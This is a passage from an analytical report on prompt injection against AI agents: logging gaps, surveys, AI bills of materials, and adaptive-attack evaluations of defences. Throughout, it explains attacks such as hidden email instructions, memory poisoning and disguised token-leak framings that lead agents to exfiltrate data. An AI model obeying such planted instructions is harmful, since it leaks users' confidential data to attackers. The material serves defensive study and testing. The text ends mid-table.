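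Radware concludes that the attack leaves the company with no clear traces to monitor and no evidence to analyse at its boundary. That is right about the boundary, but the hostile email would still be in Mara's mailbox unless somebody deleted it. An investigator who suspected that message could open its source and read any hidden text, though nothing in the first five rows of the table would have given them a reason to suspect it.

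The mail gateway is the only one of these sensors that handles the hostile text before the leak. Radware suggests removing hidden text and odd formatting from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this far less effective than monitoring the agent as it works to check that its actions match the user's original goal. A plainly worded email like EchoLeak's would survive such cleaning. When Radware published the attack, it was recruiting customers for a trial of a product to protect agents.

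### What OpenAI lets its customers see

The last row of the table matters most, because only OpenAI could record the request that carried the data. OpenAI opened its Compliance Logs Platform on 11 December 2025, after both ShadowLeak and the one-letter addresses. It combined an older compliance service with new logs of administrators' actions, logins and use of Codex. Records arrive within minutes in files that nobody can alter.

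Only companies and schools on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can use the platform, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. Someone also has to set up access, and only a workspace owner can permit the export of conversation messages.

Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, describes eight types of record that a customer can now collect. Four of them would help with attacks like the ones described so far:

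| Record | What it contains | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | Requests to connected services such as Gmail, the results, the user and the conversation | Finding out which emails ChatGPT read before a leak |
| Conversation messages | What the user and ChatGPT wrote, with the tools and citations ChatGPT used | Comparing what the user asked for with what the agent did |
| Custom agents log | Creation, publication and runs of workspace agents, with their memory and connector use | Noticing an agent like the one Zenity created through a link |
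| Codex log | Prompts, responses and tool calls | Reconstructing how a repository misled a coding agent |

This is much more than the six sensors offered, but Elastic's descriptions do not mention a record of each web address that Deep Research opens. In ShadowLeak, the address was the evidence. A log could show that ChatGPT had read the HR email and used its browsing tool without showing where the employee's details went. A customer can check whether addresses are recorded by asking Deep Research to open a page on a server the company owns, then searching the exported logs for that address. Microsoft's incorrect statement about the Copilot sandbox is a good reason to test this instead of relying on documentation.

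Elastic says OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, so a customer has to copy them elsewhere to keep them longer. A company that read about ShadowLeak on the day of Radware's advisory, 18 September 2025, could have looked back only to 19 August. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 19 August, so every record from the vulnerable period would have been gone unless the company had copied them.

Customers may also choose to collect less. Cribl, which sells software for routing logs, advises selecting the minimum set of record types, because collecting all of them increases volume and work. It also says conversation messages are often the richest material for a review, so a company that leaves them out to save money may lack what it needs to understand an injection.

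Companies that build their own applications on OpenAI's models get a different service, with audit logs that they must switch on before any data is available. OpenAI keeps these logs on a "best-effort basis" and does not guarantee that they will remain available.

### Joining the records into a trace

Even complete logs are hard to use if nobody can tell which entries belong to the same task, as with Mara's Northfield briefing. An investigator needs a trace of each task that links the user's identity and prompt to the text the agent retrieved, each tool it called, the arguments it sent and the result it received.

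A full trace of ShadowLeak would have shown that the web address first appeared in an outsider's email, and that the string added to it decoded to details from another message. The one-letter addresses are harder to catch because each request looks like a visit to an ordinary page. Monitoring software would have to examine the whole series of requests together.

Some platforms now link related events themselves. The agent platform Manus, for example, gives every event in a turn the same request number, so a customer can match a user's message to the tool calls and replies that followed.

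For applications that companies build or run themselves, the main attempt at a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for telemetry. Its semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a log. A trace consists of spans, each of which covers one operation, such as a search or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers most of what an investigator needs, but much of it is off by default:

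| What the investigator needs | OpenTelemetry field | Default |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Off |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Off |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Off |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Off |
| User's identity | None listed for a tool call | The developer has to add it |

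With the default settings, a trace of an attack like ShadowLeak would show that the agent had used a browsing tool, when it did so and whether the call failed, but not the address it requested. Switching on the retrieval field may not capture the text of the attacker's email either, because the standard asks for only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If the email has since disappeared, investigators can't use the identifier to recover it.

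The missing identity is easier to work around. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes identifiers for the agent and the conversation. A company can use the conversation identifier to look up who took part, but only if the spans carry it and the application keeps a record of the participants.

The conventions have covered MCP since version 1.39 and document retrieval since version 1.40, according to the database company Greptime (2026). An MCP client can send a trace's identifier to the server with the tool call, so that records on both sides can be joined. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, cautions that not every MCP program does this and that spans appear only if somebody has written code to produce them. A trace also doesn't reveal the model's private reasoning. TrueFoundry, which published Wang's article, sells a gateway that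 exports such traces, so these warnings run against its commercial interest.

OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development". It moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there by 21 August. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a detection rule that searched for the old name would find nothing in newer records, without producing an error. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep its old names unless a user chooses otherwise, which protects old rules but means two products can record the same event under different names.

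A company can add these fields to its own agent but not to ChatGPT or Copilot, because the provider runs that code. Customers of hosted assistants therefore depend on whatever the provider exports.

### The same tool call can have several causes

Even a complete trace of an agent's actions may not show why it took them. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a prompt injection, a poisoned memory, a malicious skill and a backdoor trained into the model can all produce the same tool trace. Each needs a different repair. For example, replacing the model does not remove a malicious skill.

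In one attack from Radware's ZombieAgent research, a user shared a file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file made ChatGPT save two rules in its memory. One was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The other was to save any sensitive information the user shared. OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connected services by blocking memory once a chat had used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use the connector afterwards.

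A trace of one later conversation would show ChatGPT reading its memory, opening an email and leaking data. To find the original file, an investigator would need the record from the day the user shared it. If that was more than 30 days ago and the company had not exported its logs, the investigator could remove the rules from memory but might never learn how they got there.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, gives techniques common names and numbers so that companies with different security products can recognise the same attack in each other's reports. An analyst could label the ShadowLeak email as indirect prompt injection and the web request as exfiltration through a tool. But ATLAS doesn't collect evidence, so somebody has to notice an event before labelling it. A count of attacks under its prompt injection heading may also include jailbreaks.

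### Decoys that no honest task would use

A company can create a decoy password or access key, leave it where an intruder might look, and raise an alert if anyone uses it. No employee or program needs the decoy, so there is much less guesswork about what is normal, and almost every alert deserves attention.

Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested them against AI agents told to attack an imitation of a company's Amazon cloud account with ten possible routes of attack. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that Tracebit ran five models a total of 152 times, and that the decoys raised an alert every time.

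Tracebit also put a short text, which it calls a "context bomb", in some decoys to trigger the attacking model's safety training. The text mentioned dangerous biology for Western models and subjects that are politically sensitive in China for Chinese models. The agents completed at least one attack route in 91% of runs without the text and 15% of runs with it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control of the account in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it.

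Here the defender is using prompt injection, and it has the same weakness as a defence that depends on a model refusing. A determined attacker could use a model whose safety training has been removed, and Tracebit has not tested such models. A company's own agents might also stop working if they read the text during a legitimate task.

The decoy alert is the more reliable part of the result because it does not depend on how the model reacts. It suits attacks in which an intruder collects credentials and tries them, as may happen after malware like LiteLLM's has gathered every key it can find. It would not have caught ShadowLeak as Radware demonstrated it, because the attacker wanted a name and address, which can be used without logging in anywhere. A false password in Mara's mailbox might reveal a thief who later tried it, but the real emails would already have been stolen.

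*APEX* applies the idea inside the agent, where it can act before the data leaves. It first works out which information the agent may use for each action in the user's task. It then replaces a piece of untrusted text, such as a recipient or an account number, with a random token that the task gives the agent no reason to use. If the token turns up in a tool call, the agent must have taken it from text it was not supposed to rely on, and *APEX* blocks the call. With an email like ShadowLeak's, the token could replace the attacker's web address. Where a token would interfere with the user's task, *APEX* instead runs a separate check of whether the task authorises the action.

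### A second copy of everything confidential

A full record is the most useful trace but also the most dangerous to store. The record of Mara's briefing would include her fourteen emails about Northfield and the highest price her company will pay. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them, even without permission to open her mailbox. An attacker who broke into that system would find the results of many employees' searches in one place.

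This is why OpenTelemetry leaves prompts, outputs and tool arguments out by default. Developers can choose to record them directly in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to cases such as testing before release, or store them elsewhere under separate access rules and put only a reference in the trace. With the second option, an analyst can see the order of events without reading anyone's mail, and ask for the text if something looks wrong. But the organization then has to run another confidential store and decide who may open it.

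The stored text also includes the attacker's instructions. If a security team uses an AI assistant to read its logs, those instructions reach another model, which may have access to the company's security tools.

### Ninety-nine real alerts and 9,999 false ones

Suppose Mara's company collects everything and buys a detector that examines a million emails, web pages and tool results each month, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious items (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate).

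It will catch 99 of the 100 malicious items, but it will also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. The security team receives 10,098 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. If each takes five minutes to check, the team needs about 840 hours a month, or roughly five full-time people.

Better sensitivity barely helps, because a perfect score would add only one real alert. The false positive rate makes the difference:

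| False positive rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

The result also depends on how common attacks are, which nobody knows for a typical company. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one public web page in 124,000, or eight in a million. At that rate, the original detector would produce about eight real alerts and 10,000 false ones per million items. If 1% of items were malicious, it would produce 9,900 of each.

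The same arithmetic affects published statistics. The share of prompts that Check Point flagged as injections approached 1%. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about that many even if there were no attacks. Check Point's error rate may be much lower, but unless that rate is known, the share of flagged prompts is weak evidence of how common attacks are.

Companies can't solve this by leaving the decision to users. OpenAI avoided a strict list of trusted sites partly because frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking. An analyst with 10,098 alerts might start closing them unread for a similar reason.

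Combining different kinds of evidence works better. Suppose a second check looks at whether the agent then sent data to an address that came from the flagged item. If this check had the same error rates as the detector, and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, about 98 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. Real checks would do worse because their mistakes overlap. For example, a genuine email asking staff to register for a course at an outside website could set off both. But even a less accurate second check would considerably reduce the number of alerts, provided the company can see the arguments of each tool call.

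## The Harness survey: what 500 security practitioners say they cannot see

A company can collect logs and check alerts only for the AI applications it knows about. In a survey published in November 2025, 62% of security practitioners said they had no way to tell where their organisation was using language models. Harness, which sells tools for building and securing software, commissioned the survey from Sapio Research and published it as *The State of AI-Native Application Security 2025* (Harness, 2025).

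Sapio questioned 500 people responsible for securing AI-native applications, 200 of them in the US and 100 each in the UK, Germany and France. Harness has a commercial interest in the answers because, according to Techzine's *Harness secures AI code and AI apps with two new modules*, it sells a product that maps a company's model calls, MCP servers and agents.

Harness' *The AI Security Blind Spot* gives the detailed results, including these:

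| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They have no way to tell where language models are in use | 62% |
| Their organisation has had a prompt injection incident | 76% |
| Their organisation has had a jailbreaking incident | 65% |
| Developers tell security before starting an application | 34% |
| Developers tell security before the application goes into production | 53% |
| Developers tell security only after release or an incident | 14% |

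The last three figures add up to 101%, so they are almost certainly alternative answers to one question, with the extra 1% due to rounding. Adding the 53% of developers who notify security before going live to the 34% who give notice even earlier brings the share who notify security before launch to 87%. The press release's phrase "just 53%" makes it sound as if nearly half of applications launch without security's knowledge.

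### How literally to take the 62%

If Sapio had drawn its 500 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, or about ten for each group of 100. The wording of the questions probably matters more. Harness reports that 72% called unsanctioned AI "a gaping chasm in their security posture" and that 66% said they were "flying blind". Hundreds of people would not come up with those phrases independently, so they were presumably agreeing with prepared statements, as people tend to do in surveys.

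The respondents also described how they look for language models, and 63% said they monitor access controls for AI agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter said they had no way to find the models but also named a way of looking for them. Many must have meant that they had no complete or reliable way, which is a weaker but believable claim.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and got nearly the opposite answer. In its survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half of the respondents were therefore confident despite having made such a discovery. Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

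Respondents' reports of discovering unknown agents are better evidence than their confidence or pessimism, because discoveries are events they could remember. But the reports are ambiguous, since a company that never looks for unknown agents won't discover any. The press release's headline presents the result as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents now, but an agent is no longer unknown once someone has discovered it.

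### What counts as an injection incident

Harness defines prompt injection as manipulating a model's prompts "to insert malicious code or extract sensitive information". That covers both an email that hijacks an agent and a customer who types a trick question into a chatbot. Jailbreaking is listed separately with an overlapping definition, so respondents could have reported the same event twice. The published results set no time limit and do not separate successful attacks from failed attempts or from a company's own tests. The 76% is therefore the share of respondents who reported at least one event in this very broad category.

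Other surveys covered narrower events and produced lower figures. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, asked 302 security leaders about prompt-based attacks on AI applications. IBM (2026) sponsors a yearly study of organisations that have suffered a data breach, and asks how many had one that targeted an AI model or application.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Period | Share |
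|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompt injection incident | Any time before the survey | 76% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token | Incident related to an AI agent | Past 12 months, asked in January 2026 | 65% |
| Gartner | Attack through an AI application's prompt | Past 12 months, asked in March–May 2025 | 32% |
| IBM | Breach of an AI model or application | March 2025 to February 2026 | Just over 20% |

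These figures can't show a trend, because the questions and samples differ. IBM's own series is better for that, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 21% in a year. But the researchers chose each year's sample by judgement, and IBM sells security products too.

In IBM's study, the most common causes of AI incidents were misconfigured cloud services and compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces, at 27% each. This fits the attacks on LiteLLM, where the damage came from stolen credentials. Prompt injection was among the costliest types of AI incident, at $5.89 million on average, so it can do serious harm even if other causes are more common.

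Security teams can't count attacks reliably if they don't know which of their applications use models. If everyone answered both of Harness's questions, at least 38% of respondents reported an injection incident and also said they couldn't tell where models were in use. They could report attacks only on applications they knew about, and even there an attack may not appear in the logs, as ShadowLeak would not have. The broad definition raises the 76% incident figure and the unseen applications lower it, so the real share could be higher or lower.

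### How a company loses track of its AI

Security teams call AI that staff use without approval "shadow AI". Suppose a colleague of Mara's signs up for a free meeting assistant and lets it read the company mailbox. Because nobody has bought or installed anything, the security team will not know to review it.

Unknown agents often appear without anyone breaking a rule. In the survey with Token, respondents most commonly found them in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%). 40% also found them in business software with built-in automation, which a company may have approved years before the supplier added an agent.

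ComplexDiscovery reports that incidents involving shadow AI affected 43% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study, up from 20% a year earlier. The 43% is higher than the 21% for attacks on AI models and applications because it includes other kinds of incident, such as an employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot. Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for unsanctioned AI.

Telling the security team late causes problems even when developers follow the rules. If the team hears about a mail assistant before work starts, it can ask that the assistant have no file-sharing tool, because it reads messages from outsiders. A week before launch, the same request may mean rebuilding the product. Developers who expect a refusal have a reason to delay telling the security team, and 74% of Harness's respondents said developers see security as a blocker to innovation.

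Responsibility is often unclear as well. In the Harness survey, 62% said developers weren't taking responsibility for securing AI-native applications, and the same share said developers lacked the time. Sapio surveyed only people responsible for security, and developers might well have blamed security teams. In IBM's study, only 19% of organisations reported coordination between the team that sets AI policy and the security team. Respondents could choose several practices from a list, so some of the other 81% may also coordinate those teams.

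Without an up-to-date inventory, security teams have to look for models indirectly. Each of the four methods in Harness's results has an obvious gap:

| How teams look for language models | Share using it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring access controls for AI agents | 63% | An agent that works under an employee's own login |
| Monitoring traffic between programs | 59% | A model that a supplier runs on its own servers |
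| Checking inventories with developers | 57% | Tools that other departments set up |
| Asking the finance department about AI spending | 47% | Free accounts, and AI included in an existing subscription |

Combining them would help, since a paid assistant that doesn't show up in network traffic may still appear on an invoice. Companies also need to notice when an agent is no longer used. Only 21% of respondents in the survey with Token had a formal process for retiring agents, and an abandoned agent can keep credentials as powerful as the token stolen from LiteLLM's agent platform.

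### Too many findings and too little evidence

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published another survey, of more than 900 security professionals. Miggo Security, which sells software that blocks attacks on running applications, commissioned it. The alliance's *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026) concludes from the survey that "the problem is no longer visibility alone". For 54% of respondents, the hardest part of investigating problems in live applications was distinguishing real threats from findings that an attacker could not exploit. Only 4% named staffing or skills.

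Most of this concerns ordinary software flaws. A scanner may report a dangerous bug in a library even though the application never runs the affected code. Someone then has to check whether an attacker could reach that code, and hundreds of such reports can make the few that matter hard to find. A detector for injected text creates the same problem when its false alerts far outnumber the real ones.

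The conclusion is compatible with Harness's results, because a team can get too many warnings about the applications it knows about and none about the rest. The later survey also found poor visibility into AI. Seven in ten organisations had AI components in production, but only 18% of respondents could see in real time how AI behaved. Most relied on partial logs or reconstructed events afterwards. If the 18% is a share of all respondents, including those with no AI in production, the share among those with AI in production could be as high as 26%. Even then, a large majority would be unable to intervene during an attack.

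Harness asked where models are. A company needs to know that before it can find out what they are doing, which the Alliance asked about. But a complete list of the company's assistants would not have shown that one of them was sending an employee's address to a stranger.

The survey's results on repair times are a reason for caution. Among organisations that took four to seven days to fix serious flaws, 97% had suffered an incident involving a known flaw. The figure was 64% for those that took one to three days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's article, and 77% for those that took less than a day, according to its press release, *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026). The fastest group therefore had a higher incident rate than the next fastest. Some organisations may have sped up because of an incident, or the result may be noise,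 since the fastest group contained only about 80 respondents.

The answers were also quick impressions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *State of Modern Application & AI Agent Security Survey* (2026) told volunteers that its 26 questions would take about six minutes, or roughly 14 seconds each, so few people could have checked their records before answering.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

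Software companies already use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the packages that make up a program. An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, adds the models, data and other components specific to AI. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries cooperate, published a voluntary list of 50 elements in seven groups. Five of the groups describe the system's components and protections:

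| Group | What it records | Question it could answer for Mara's company |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, and any model it derives from | Do we use the model that researchers have just found to be poisoned? |
| Datasets | Source, contents, sensitivity and licence | Does the assistant's data include customers' records? |
| Whole system | Components, the flow of data between them, and outside services | Which outside services can receive text from the mailbox? |
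| Infrastructure | Libraries, frameworks, tools and hardware | Which applications include the malicious version of LiteLLM? |
| Security | Controls such as injection filters, and links to known flaws | Which protections does the supplier say it has? |

The other groups describe the record itself and the system's performance.

An AI-BOM is most useful when somebody discloses a flaw in a component. After the malicious LiteLLM release in October, a company with current AI-BOMs could search them for that version and find the affected applications. Without them, it would have to ask every team, including teams that may not know a product they use contains LiteLLM.

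The list describes an application somebody has already identified, so it will not reveal the meeting assistant that Mara's colleague connected. It can expose some hidden AI in purchased software if the supplier lists the product's models. The list also goes out of date quickly. One made for Corelight's pinned MCP server would soon have been wrong because the server's supporting packages kept changing.

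Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, point out a more basic limit of AI-BOMs, which show what a system is built from but cannot fully capture what it is doing at a particular moment, especially when agents find tools as they run. An AI-BOM would have listed Copilot's model and its connection to the mailbox, but not the hostile email that Copilot retrieved.

They also criticise the G7's list for calling its elements "minimum" while making none of them mandatory, and for including open-ended entries such as "security controls". They propose starting with a smaller set that companies can fill in consistently, and recording missing information as unknown. Several entries will often be unknown for the most widely used commercial models, because suppliers treat their training data as a trade secret. In the meantime, governments and customers could require suppliers to track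 their components and answer questions about them, although this would depend heavily on suppliers answering truthfully.

The most serious omission for tool-chaining abuse is how much an agent may do on its own. The G7 group considered adding an element for autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may cover the subject in safety rules. Two mail assistants could therefore have identical entries even if only one asks before sharing a document. Mara's company would need to add each agent's level of autonomy to its own inventory, along with the tools the agent can call, the account it uses and the person responsible for it.

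## Filters and model training under attack

An AI bill of materials may list an assistant's injection filter, but it doesn't show how often the filter fails. Suppliers mostly protect the model with classifiers that screen incoming text, prompts that mark which text is untrusted, and training that teaches the model to ignore instructions inside that text. Each of these defenses can score well against attacks its developers already know, but most have done badly against attackers who could keep revising the attack.

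### Screening, marking and training

A classifier is usually a small language model separate from the assistant. Its developers train it on harmless text and known injections to score how likely a new passage is to be an attack. The application runs the classifier on each email or web page before the assistant reads it, and discards anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but discards more genuine email. Microsoft's XPIA, which missed the EchoLeak email, is a classifier.

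Marking leaves the text in place and labels it. In "spotlighting", the application puts special delimiters around an email, and the system prompt explains what they mean. "Sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the email, so Mara's request for a briefing comes last in the model's input. Both methods add little overhead and work with any model. But the delimiters and the repeated request are only more tokens in the same sequence as the email, and the model can still follow instructions in the email.

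In adversarial training, a developer collects injections that work, plants them in simulated tasks and adjusts the model until it carries on with the user's request. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the model does when an email is clean, then trains it to do the same when the email contains an injection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

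If Mara's assistant refused to continue, which is often the right response to a jailbreak, she would not get her briefing. The assistant has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the message.

### AgentDojo's two measures

Many researchers test these protections on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks from 2024. Its four settings are an office, a bank, a Slack workspace and travel booking. The agent receives a user's task, such as adding up last month's spending. The data it reads contains an attacker's instruction to do something else, such as changing the user's password. The full set has 97 user tasks, which combine with the attackers' tasks to make 949 pairs.

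AgentDojo measures task completion (or utility), the share of user tasks that the agent finishes, and attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Either figure can mislead without the other. For example, an agent that refuses to open any email would have a success rate of zero for attacks sent by email, but it couldn't finish any task that requires reading email.

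The attacks that come with AgentDojo are fixed templates, which newer models often resist without added defenses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard template every time with no protection. A developer could have added a useless filter to that model and reported a perfect score. The unprotected model failed in 75% of scenarios against an attack that kept adapting.

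### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Prompts | Sandwiching | 95% |
| Prompts | RPO (aimed at jailbreaks) | 98% |
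| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (aimed at jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI | 90% |
| Classifiers | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Classifiers | Model Armor | 90% |
| Classifiers | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |

The tests used different tasks and models, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. The original evaluations had mostly used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead ran a loop that proposes an attack, tries it on the protected system, scores the result and uses the score to write a better attack.

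They ran this loop in four ways. One used the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. The third was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising attempts eight at a time and a second model scored each from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. The team chose attacks to suit each defence rather than running all four against every defence.

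The search gives the clearest comparison, because the team ran it on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios with and without each defence. These are the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
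| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent finished only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

Sandwiching repeats the user's request to the model. One successful attack bypassed this defense by presenting the attacker's step as a prerequisite for completing that request, much like the false business requirement in ReLeak. Repeating the request does not stop such an attack and may even help it.

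MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so the data must contain an injection. The search beat this defence 76% of the time on one model without a description of how it worked. Given a description, the attacking model wrote injections that instructed the agent to act harmlessly whenever its task was a summary, and success rose to 95%.

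Attackers in these tests could watch the agent's tool calls, and when attacking the classifiers they also saw the score for each attempt. A stranger emailing Mara would see neither, but could subscribe to the same assistant and practise on their own account. Cato did something similar when it had AI agents write and test prompts against Copilot.

In each of the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the search, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is a little unfair to the search, which had one run at each scenario while many people tried independently. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also note in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later proved to have limited robustness.

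### Why 7,132 attacks taught less than 4,282

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences to earlier results in image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect against new ones. He and colleagues tested whether developers can fix this by collecting more attacks.

RL-Hammer and PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) are automated attack tools trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that PISmith also did better against GPT-5-nano, succeeding on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer.

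He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in training either. They counted the most successful of the three. Attacks succeeded in 47.5% of the test cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They attribute this to PISmith finding a few tricks that worked and reusing them. One common trick is to tell the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed it meeting the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick and little else. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be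 finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking any vendor that advertises testing against thousands of successful attacks how many of them were really the same attack.

To get more varied attacks, He and colleagues built their own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. PIPETTE then reduces these descriptions to 32 recurring techniques. When a new attack succeeds, another model grades how fully the known techniques explain it, on a scale *E* from 0 to 1, and the tool earns a bonus of 1 − *E*. A reworded version of an old attack might score 0.9 and earn 0.1, while a new one that scores 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed attacks earn no bonus, however new they are. PIPETTE updates the list of techniques every 25 training steps, so a new technique soon earns only a small bonus.

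The team repeated the comparison with a second model and with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks after training:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
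| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The test had only 40 cases, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. The large difference for Qwen3-4B is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three rows, PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by one or two tasks, and PISmith's collection did better in one of them. The team also chose cases where simple attacks already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary task would be hijacked.

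PIPETTE's own column is better evidence that variety matters. Its collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and gave the best result in every row. So a large collection does no harm if it is varied. He and colleagues don't claim to have proved that variety explains the whole difference, since the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled their attacks.

### PIPETTE's trained agents

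The complete PIPETTE system also changes how the agent learns. Before each tool call, the agent has to check whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether the planned call serves a goal the user set. PIPETTE also gives higher rewards to individual tokens that fit ignoring the injection. The developer knows where the injection is during training, so the system can compare how likely the model is to produce each token when told to ignore the injection and when told to obey it. This gives the model more detailed feedback than a single pass or fail for the whole task, which can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that gave up halfway.

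The trained Qwen3-4B finished 65% of AgentDojo's clean tasks, slightly more than the 62% it managed before training. Fixed attacks succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time on average. The team then ran a version of Nasr and colleagues' search, with up to 248 attempts per case, on three other models:

| Model | Before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
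| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

These are large improvements, but the attacker was weaker than in the original study. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was given no information about how PIPETTE works. The same search succeeded in only 12.5% of cases against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a 70-billion-parameter version. The models and test cases differ, so the weaker attacker may not account for all of that gap. Until PIPETTE is tested against a stronger model that has a description of its method, the 2.5% to 10% attack success rate is best read as a lower limit.

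### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) kept the attacker's goal fixed and changed only the wording. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a secret token, which the developer's rules allowed it to send only to one trusted address. The attacker controlled the page and wanted the token sent elsewhere. The token was fake, and the tools only recorded what the agent tried to do.

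GPT-4o, by then an older model, always resisted ten obvious kinds of attack but always leaked the token when the page described it as a configuration value or as a signature that had to accompany the summary. The developer's confidentiality rule made little difference. Without it, GPT-4o still resisted the obvious attacks, and its leak rate for the disguised ones rose only from 32% to 38%. In further tests, it never leaked the token when the page called it a password or other credential. The model apparently reacted more to suspicious words on the page than to the developer's rule.

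Rahman and Kim compared several protections on the disguised attacks:

| Model | Protection | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.2% |
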